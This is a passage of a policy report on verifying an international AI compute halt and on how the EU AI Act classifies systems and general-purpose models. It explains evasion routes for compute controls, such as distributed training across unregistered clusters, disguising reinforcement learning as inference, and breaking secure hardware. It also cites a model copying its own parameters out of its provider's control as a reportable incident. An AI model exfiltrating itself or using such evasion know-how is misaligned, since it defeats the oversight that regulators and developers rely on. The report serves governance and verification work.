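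Switching the chips off is the most certain measure, because a meter can confirm that they have no power and nobody has to interpret their activity. Baker and colleagues treat this as an emergency step while a suspected violation is under investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical rental price they use elsewhere, idling 100,000 H100s would cost $4.8 million a day. That cost gives an honest operator a reason to make its site easy to check, but it also gives a rival a motive to raise false suspicions.

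### Controls built into or attached to the chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or attached to a chip that reports on or restricts the chip's use. Location checks are one example. The simplest proposal for checking what a chip is doing is offline licensing, in which the chip works at full speed only if it receives a digitally signed licence at regular intervals. In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, the chip must first supply a record of its recent work. An undeclared data centre would soon become useless because nobody would renew its licences.

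Whoever issues the licences could also shut down a rival's AI industry. To avoid this, Baker and colleagues suggest that a small set of the operator's own chips could issue the licences while the verifier watches every request. The verifier would then learn of all the chips in use but could not turn any of them off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of how feasible such mechanisms are, describes another option, in which a large training run cannot start until each of several required parties has approved it with a cryptographic signature.

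Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a more ambitious design in which a separate "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip inside a secure enclosure and handles the data going in and out. According to the survey, it could count the operations in a training run without counting any twice, record hashes of the training data, and prove that certain operations did not take place. Governments could update its rules as an agreement changed. Because the guarantee processor does less demanding work than the AI chip, engineers could design it for security instead of speed.

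All these mechanisms depend on tamper resistance, since the operator keeps the chips on its own premises for years. Tamper-evident hardware shows damage that an inspector can find later, while tamper-proof hardware is meant to stop the attack, for instance by erasing its secret keys or permanently burning out fuses when somebody opens the case. Tamper-evident hardware is much easier to build and may be enough where inspectors visit regularly. Offline licensing would need tamper-proof hardware, because nobody will look for damage at a hidden site.

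Secure hardware has a discouraging record. Baker and colleagues mention that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. In 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies. Chipmakers also tend to put speed ahead of security, and a hardware flaw usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. There has been some improvement. Hobbyists used to bypass the iPhone's start-up protections routinely, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that nobody has updated for years. But a government would have far more resources than a hobbyist and would not publish its method.

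### What exists and what is still a design

The most mature technology for these checks is confidential computing, a hardware feature that keeps data encrypted except while an approved program is using it. Nvidia, Huawei, Google and the British chip designer Graphcore have each built a version or announced plans to. The UK AI Security Institute used some of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on AI models. Developers have also published a limited tool for certifying how a model was produced. These projects show that two willing parties can run a test without revealing their secrets to each other, but none of them was a trial against a government trying to cheat.

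Engineers have begun to combine the other pieces. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published by TIME that August, describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo says it is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Network taps record the traffic, and a separate system re-runs some of the work to see whether it matches. Amodo is also working on power analysis, hashing of network data, and ways to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped. One claim it hopes to make checkable is that a set of chips is doing only inference, not training.

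The start-up Lucid Computing is running a more hostile test. It has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. The field most needs this kind of evidence, because a demonstration with an honest operator cannot show how hard it is to cheat.

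Amodo says both projects are under way but gives no results for either. Working with a single rack also avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is accounting for tens of thousands of chips when even a small error could conceal a violation. Other teams are at an earlier stage. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a plan to add monitoring devices to existing data centres and check their records on a secure cluster. Small demonstrations are still in preparation.

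FlexHEGs, tamper-proof licensing and Shavit's complete system of chip logs exist only as designs. A government that started checking data centres now could use inspectors, cameras, power meters and staff interviews, and could switch off chips whose use it could not establish. It could also re-run inference at cooperative sites, but would have little basis for relying on that check against a determined state.

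Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

### Secrets and untrusted hardware

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* reports that many sceptics expect governments to reject any checks that might leak trade secrets. The usual answer is a secure cluster that can receive a lot of information but release very little. The operator would control the cluster's connections to the outside, and the verifier would supply and guard the machines.

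Giving the verifier only a pass-or-fail answer to each check protects a model's weights very well. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each contains 8 × 10^12 bits, so copying it through 10,000 one-bit answers a day would take more than two million years. A useful training method is much easier to steal. A one-page description contains about 16,000 bits, which a dishonest verifier could extract in two days by disguising questions about the method as compliance tests. An honest operator would notice, because it would expect every check to pass and would see a string of unexplained failures.

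Fixed tests of this kind may miss a clever violation. A human investigator could follow up on odd results, but might remember the operator's methods. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do this work, because the operator could have the systems' memory erased afterwards. Both governments would then have to trust the AI system, which is a lot to ask when they made the agreement because they do not trust AI.

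A foreign monitoring device in a data centre could be used for spying or sabotage, so both countries would want to use the same simple, published designs. Each could take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions. The devices would have no internet connection, and inspectors would read them on site with the operator present.

The verifier has little reason to trust an AI chip that the other country designed. Checking the chip's activity from outside avoids relying on its own reports, and Cankaya's plan is meant to work without either side trusting the other's chips. Re-running the work makes it harder to avoid using the same kind of chip. If a Chinese operator used Huawei chips, the most accurate re-run would also use Huawei chips, which might contain a hidden function that falsifies the result.

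The verifier could ask the operator to convert its code to run on other hardware, and accept small differences in the results. Simulating the original chip in software would avoid the conversion, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computation, so it would be practical only for very small samples.

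## AI progress that a training-compute limit does not stop

AI could become more capable even if inspectors were sure that no registered data centre had trained a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers could find better algorithms and data, do more post-training, or run existing models for longer on each task. Researchers, and increasingly AI systems, would keep looking for ways to do more with less computation. A developer could also evade the limit by spreading a forbidden training run over many small clusters that nobody has to register.

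### Better algorithms and data

The training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year, but estimates of the rate vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark index, it fitted a line through the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. The required compute fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by about 60 on a weighted average of the lines. For the following year, MIRI expected a factor of about 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

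In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimated the rate of algorithmic progress at about 10 times a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives only 2 to 6 times, but takes that figure from a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper from August, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times.

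The estimates differ so much partly because developers often do not publish their training compute, which leaves few models to compare. An estimate based on a single pair of models can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would mean that efficiency improves fivefold every month, or about 244 million times (5^12) in a year.

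The table shows how much compute today's methods would need to match a 10^24 FLOP run done in later years, if the compute needed for a given level of performance kept falling at each rate.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^29 |
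| 20 times (MIRI's expectation) | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^30 |

Our World in Data's highest estimate of training compute for any model so far is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A developer could match that run within the limit in just under three years at a rate of 10 times a year, or in a little over six at 3 times a year. Other leading models are closer to the limit. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A developer could match a run of 10^26 FLOP in two years at the faster rate and about four at the slower.

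These rates may be too high for a world with a halt, because they come from a period when the training compute of frontier language models was growing about fivefold a year. Some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Epoch AI gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the LSTM. In experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000.

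Those experiments come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes of this kind, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas was the effect of bigger runs, and a halt would stop that progress. However, the largest experiment used only 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusion depends on extrapolating the results by five orders of magnitude.

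*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them, so capabilities stagnate soon after training compute stops growing. But the paper adds that developers with fixed compute might turn to improving small runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. Epoch AI also points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 though training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. A halt would therefore probably slow this kind of progress without ending it.

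### Post-training and distillation

Much post-training now uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This has sped up progress considerably. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5 by concentrating on post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute*.

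The share of computation that goes to post-training varies widely. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured it for Olmo 3, a family of open models. The larger reasoning model's base, which it shared with another version, took 1.12 million chip-hours, and its own post-training took about 97,000, or 8 per cent of the total. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training a coding model took more computation than pre-training its base. In experiments on small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 to 28 per cent as the models grew.

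The MIRI draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would stop only the heaviest post-training of existing models. Fine-tuning, a light form of post-training, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, that is less than 3 × 10^22 FLOP, well within the limit.

Reinforcement learning also makes training look like inference. For Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, generating answers used 87 per cent of the energy of its separate post-training. The chips that updated the parameters were idle about 75 per cent of the time, waiting for those answers. Morrison and colleagues describe generating the answers as functionally identical to running a model for customers on a large scale. An inspector who saw only the site's power use could easily mistake it for a chatbot service.

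Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the developer trained on every answer, generation would account for only a quarter of the FLOP, although it used most of the energy, because chips generate text inefficiently. When it estimates training costs, Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training but only 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. A verifier who assumed 40 per cent for a run that achieved 10 per cent would overestimate its computation fourfold. Whoever drafts the rules of a halt would also have to decide whether the computation used to generate answers counts towards the limit, and inspectors would need to find out whether the output of an "inference" site was later used for training.

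Distillation also saves computation, by training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. Under a halt, the powerful models already in use could serve as teachers for new models below the limit. This would let people with far fewer chips build models with existing abilities, but a student that only imitates its teacher does not advance the frontier.

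### Running existing models harder

A developer can also improve a model's results without further training by giving it more computation for each task, for instance to reason for longer or try several solutions. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing rules based on training-compute thresholds and found that none places any obligation on inference, the running of a trained model. The MIRI draft likewise lets companies keep running the models they have.

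Using more compute for inference could be an efficient way to improve a model's performance. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare extra inference with extra reinforcement learning. Developers typically needed 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI agrees in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that extra inference is often more efficient for tasks a model can already solve, but says the data on reinforcement learning is limited. It also notes that reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks it previously could not do with any amount of inference. If further training were banned, extra inference would therefore improve a model only up to a limit.

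In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) writes that some recent models keep improving when they get far more computation per task than they ever used in training, and warns that this makes it much harder to test for dangerous abilities. A government might judge a model safe to keep running, then find that it can do much more on a thousand times as many chips.

Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models, and attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. Some of that progress came from training new models, which a halt would restrict.

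Barnett sees one advantage for the verifier if a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference. The user will need a large cluster, and inspectors would already monitor large clusters under the MIRI plan. But the inspectors would also have to check what the inference was for, which is much more intrusive than checking that nobody is training.

### Training across many small sites

The MIRI draft forbids owners from linking unregistered clusters to train a model, but that rule is hard to enforce. If inspectors found one small cluster, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

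MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of how well training would work if it were spread over many small sites. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to larger, untested networks. The results suggested a loophole in the draft, so MIRI changed its definition of a cluster that owners must register.

The old definition was based mainly on a cluster's computing speed. The new one also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), which is the amount in 16 H100s with 80 GB each. Chips with more memory relative to their speed now reach the memory limit first, so an owner can keep fewer of them unregistered in one place. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and multiplies the number of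 sites needed by five.

Each site needs equipment and visits from technicians, so a run spread over more sites is harder to hide. MIRI expects that a frontier-scale run would need tens of thousands of sites and considers it highly unlikely that it could stay secret. That seems reasonable for a model that takes as much computation as today's largest. But if the computation needed for a dangerous model fell tenfold in a year, a cheater would need far fewer sites and fewer people who might reveal the operation. The estimates also come from a simulation, so real networks could perform better or worse.

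Barnett suggests further steps if the memory limit proves too weak, such as registering even smaller clusters or asking intelligence agencies to look for these networks. He would also restrict research on distributed training. AI companies and smaller groups still publish this research, and governments cannot withdraw a method once it is public.

### Verifying limits on research

If new methods can undermine a compute limit, a lasting halt has to restrict the research that produces them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by MIRI's Aaron Scher, examines how governments could verify such restrictions. It does not settle which research they should ban.

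Tracking chips would not be enough to stop research on new algorithms. The paper cites an analysis of the new algorithms behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers developed about half of them with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to learn which are worth using.

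The paper lists 28 possible measures. Many apply to known organisations such as OpenAI, which could still serve existing models under a halt but not try to build better ones. AI programs could scan these organisations' code and research documents and report only likely violations, so that inspectors would not see trade secrets. Auditors could work full-time in the organisations' offices. Researchers could register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publishing them. Groups of employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was taking place, although Scher accepts that this would not stop a skilled cheater.

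Secret projects are harder to deal with. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of finding them. He suggests modelling rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Investigators could also use international search warrants, since researchers usually keep notes of their experiments. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, but no member has used it.

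Another proposal is for inspectors to examine the code of training runs at monitored data centres for methods that nobody has published or declared. A secret group might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would probably want a large cluster to make full use of it. If the group used a monitored data centre, inspectors could find the algorithm in its code. The check would fail if the group had enough hidden chips for the final run as well.

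Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvements. If computation and research are both frozen, a sudden jump in ability suggests that somebody is breaking the rules. But researchers cannot yet reliably predict how capable a model should be, so a surprising score could only prompt an investigation.

Even an imperfectly enforced ban would discourage many people. Scher informally estimates that frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. He estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to make monitoring them conceivable. Monitoring would still intrude severely on scientists who had done nothing wrong, and the paper warns that governments could use these powers for political repression.

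### When AI does the research

These measures depend heavily on watching people. A secret research project currently needs both experts and chips. Once AI can do the research, such a project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and there may be no employee to interview or turn into an informant. Scher mentions as one benefit that people have fewer legal and moral objections to constant surveillance of AI systems than of human researchers.

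The chips would also be harder to find. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a small cluster. Governments also could not be sure they had removed such a model, because nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before developers build a model that can automate AI research. His plan allows inference on existing models because he considers them not yet dangerous enough to restrict it.

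Progress might also become much faster through a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate without additional chips or human researchers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that this requires AI to take over more kinds of research task, because the remaining human work would otherwise hold up progress. At the same time, AI must do more research with each chip, or a fixed number of chips will be spread too thinly across the tasks it has taken over.

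Both have to improve fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli measures this as a ratio that must exceed 1. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate by the growth rate of research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Both rates are in natural-log units per year, so a rate of 0.92 means efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. The ratio for taking over tasks is much higher, at 3.45. But the inputs are very uncertain, and both conditions held in only 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 per cent figure is not the probability of an explosion.

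His model also leaves out any shortage of computation for training new models or testing ideas. A halt would create that shortage, so an explosion should then be less likely than his results suggest. A report by Phil Trammell, summarised on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, gives another reason to doubt an explosion. Even millions of automated researchers may have trouble dividing up their work and combining the results.

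Evidence from inside the companies is hard to assess. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months and called the risk of further acceleration significant. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

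### Lower limits, research bans and buying time

One response to these problems is to lower the limit as training methods improve, which the MIRI draft allows. If methods became 10 times more efficient each year, holding capability constant would mean cutting the limit from 10^24 FLOP to 10^21 after three years and 10^19 after five. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would reach the three-year limit in under two days and the five-year limit in under half an hour. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, the limit after five years would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which the same chips would reach in about a week. Searches for hidden chips would fail long before the limit fell that low. Barnett accepts that governments could probably no longer enforce a halt once a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

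Restricting research would do more to preserve the limit. Tadepalli's efficiency ratio of about 1 means that efficiency roughly doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. If effort has been growing at his rate, a year of work at the present pace adds about 86 per cent to that total. At a tenth of the pace, the top of Scher's range, research would add 8.6 per cent of today's total each year, or 43 per cent over five years. Efficiency would then rise by only about half in five years, and less than threefold even if it is now improving tenfold each year. This simple calculation assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work; if they do, a cut in effort would slow progress less. It also assumes that AI does not replace the people who stop, and it no longer applies if AI does.

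A limit of 10^24 FLOP might keep newly trained models behind the largest of 2026 for three to six years, even with no restrictions on research. Some supporters of a halt could argue that it does not have to be permanent, because governments could use those years to build better verification and researchers could use them to work on alignment. But further training and heavier use of existing models could raise capabilities from the first day. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt may have to last decades, and a limit on computation alone would lose its effect long before then.

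## How the EU AI Act classifies AI systems and general-purpose models

The AI Act classifies AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, that usually contains a model. The Act classifies systems by what people use them for and general-purpose models by how capable they are, with training compute as the main indicator of capability.

### AI systems

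The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk for systems. The law firm CMS supplies the examples for the lower two.

| Level | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring | Nobody may sell or use the system for this purpose |
| High-risk | Software that sorts CVs for recruiters | The provider must assess the system before sale, manage its quality and monitor it afterwards |
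| Transparency duties | A chatbot | Users must learn that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No specific duties |

The prohibited level covers nine practices. The ninth, which the EU added in 2026, concerns systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. A general image generator can fall under this ban if users can readily produce such material with it and the provider has not built in adequate safeguards.

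A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may have a use that the Act lists as sensitive, such as scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Or it may be a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, as in robot-assisted surgery.

The Act's risk categories for AI systems don't depend on training compute. A small program trained on one computer is high-risk if it ranks job applicants, while a spam filter is minimal-risk even if it runs on one of the world's largest models. The developer of that large model still has duties, but they come from the Act's separate classification of general-purpose models.

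### General-purpose models

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard for a developer to test, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler indicator. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

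The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. One of its examples has 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens:

6 × 1.54 × 10^9 × 18 × 10^12 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold is a round number within a fairly wide band.

The indicator can be wrong in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model may qualify below 10^23. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

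The duties fall on the model's provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Offering a chatbot that runs on the model counts as putting the model on the market. The Act largely exempts research and development before release.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act puts general-purpose models with systemic risk in a class with stricter rules. It defines systemic risks as those that arise from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely, such as serious harm to public health, security or fundamental rights.

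In the Commission's consolidated text of the Act, which includes the amendments of July 2026, Article 51 puts a model in the stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also decide to place a model in that class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Because the Act defines those capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, the Commission expects the required level of capability to rise over time, but the 10^25 figure stays the same until the Commission changes it.

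The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a measure that amends technical parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the act within three months, and can extend that period by another three. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", but gives no test for deciding when an update is needed.

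#### Notification and rebuttal

Article 52 sets out the procedure, and the Commission explains in its guidelines how it expects providers to follow it:

1. Before the large pre-training run starts, the provider estimates how much computation the model will take in total.
2. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.
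3. If the estimate is lower, the provider keeps track of the actual total and notifies the Commission if it later passes the threshold or looks likely to.
4. With its notice, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
5. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. It must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, though it may protect trade secrets.

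The two-week period starts when the provider knows that the model will pass the threshold, so the Commission should often hear about a large run before it begins. But if a company finalised its training plans only on the day the run started, 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP before the notice was due.

A provider that contests the classification must supply evidence that its model will fall short of the most advanced ones. This can be benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe, because it regards safeguards as part of the provider's duties. Those duties continue while the Commission considers the case. They end if it agrees with the provider, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

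#### Designation by the Commission

Some models below 10^25 FLOP may be as capable or as influential as those above it. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. An alert alone does not change a model's class.

Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists what the Commission must take into account:

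- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes such as the estimated cost and duration of training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results and other evidence of ability, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
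- the number of registered end users

The annex does not weight these criteria, so the Commission has considerable discretion. It could designate a fairly small model because millions of people use it, or one with few users because it can work alone for long periods. This makes designation more flexible than the compute threshold, but harder for developers to predict.

The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if its provider failed to report it, and may fine the provider. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

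### Which computation counts

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission expects providers to add up all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the computation used to generate private synthetic data and the computation that went into any existing model whose parameters the developer reuses or merges into the new one. By the same rule, the computation a model uses to generate answers for its own reinforcement learning should count, although the Commission's examples do not mention it.

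Providers may leave out computation used for publicly available synthetic data, for safety tests that do not improve the model, and for training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during post-training. The count for the 10^23 indicator is narrower and covers only computation that directly updates the model's parameters.

The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run, even if the provider keeps developing it. Suppose a company releases a model after 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training and later adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of post-training. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company must notify the Commission even though neither stage alone exceeded the threshold. A company might dispute this because Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the total as covering work done "prior to deployment".

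Because of the 30 per cent margin of error, a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

#### Models that another company modifies

The Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

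If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. If the original model had systemic risk and the modification is large enough, the Act presumes that the modified model has it too, and the company must notify the Commission.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large. Because the limit is relative, it allows larger modifications to bigger models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so another company could add up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider under this indicator. That is more than the threshold for presuming systemic risk in a new model.

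The Commission measures modifications this way because the same amount of extra data takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat small and large models unequally. This is a reasonable way to share out paperwork, but it allows large amounts of further training on the most capable models.

### What providers must do

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

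- It must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office is the Commission department that supervises these models.
- It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the technical documentation covers the training process, computing resources and energy consumption. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. A provider outside the EU must normally also appoint a representative there.

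Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The Commission's definition of serious incidents includes the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters out of the provider's control.

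The Act describes these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives specific measures for meeting them, and providers may use it to demonstrate compliance until a formal European standard exists. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Most relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

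A company that signs the code still has to comply with the Act. The main advantage of signing is that the company knows in advance what the Commission will look for. The Commission must also take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

### The AI Office's powers

The Commission enforces these duties, mostly through the AI Office. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to do this. Companies that build on a model can also report suspected breaches, and the Commission opened a *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) for them in July.

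Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if the information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or other technical means, including source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-founded concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The AI Office may discuss the problem with the provider first, and the Commission can make any of the provider's promises in those talks legally binding.

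The Act calls these measures "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. Under Article 101, the maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the provider's side and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

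These powers concern models on the EU market, and Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run. The AI Office also prefers informal technical talks with providers and treats the formal powers as a fallback.

#### New powers over AI systems

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026, reproduced in full by the Future of Life Institute) gives the EU's AI Office much stronger powers over some AI systems. It makes the office solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot a company builds on its own model. The office is also responsible for AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

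For these systems, AI Office staff may enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, question employees and seal rooms. They can call on national authorities, including the police, if a company obstructs them. The office can impose daily penalties until the company cooperates.

These inspections would be more useful to a verifier than the powers in Articles 91 to 93, which do not include site visits. But they are for enforcing the rules on AI systems, not the rules on how developers train models, and they cover only premises inside the EU.

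### What applies after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. Its main purpose was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have started to apply a week later. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) gives two reasons for the delay: the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise and assess them.

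The Omnibus did not change the 10^25 threshold or the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The table gives the main dates under the amended Article 113 and the Act's transitional rules.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, including notification |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including fines; transparency duties for AI systems |
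| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
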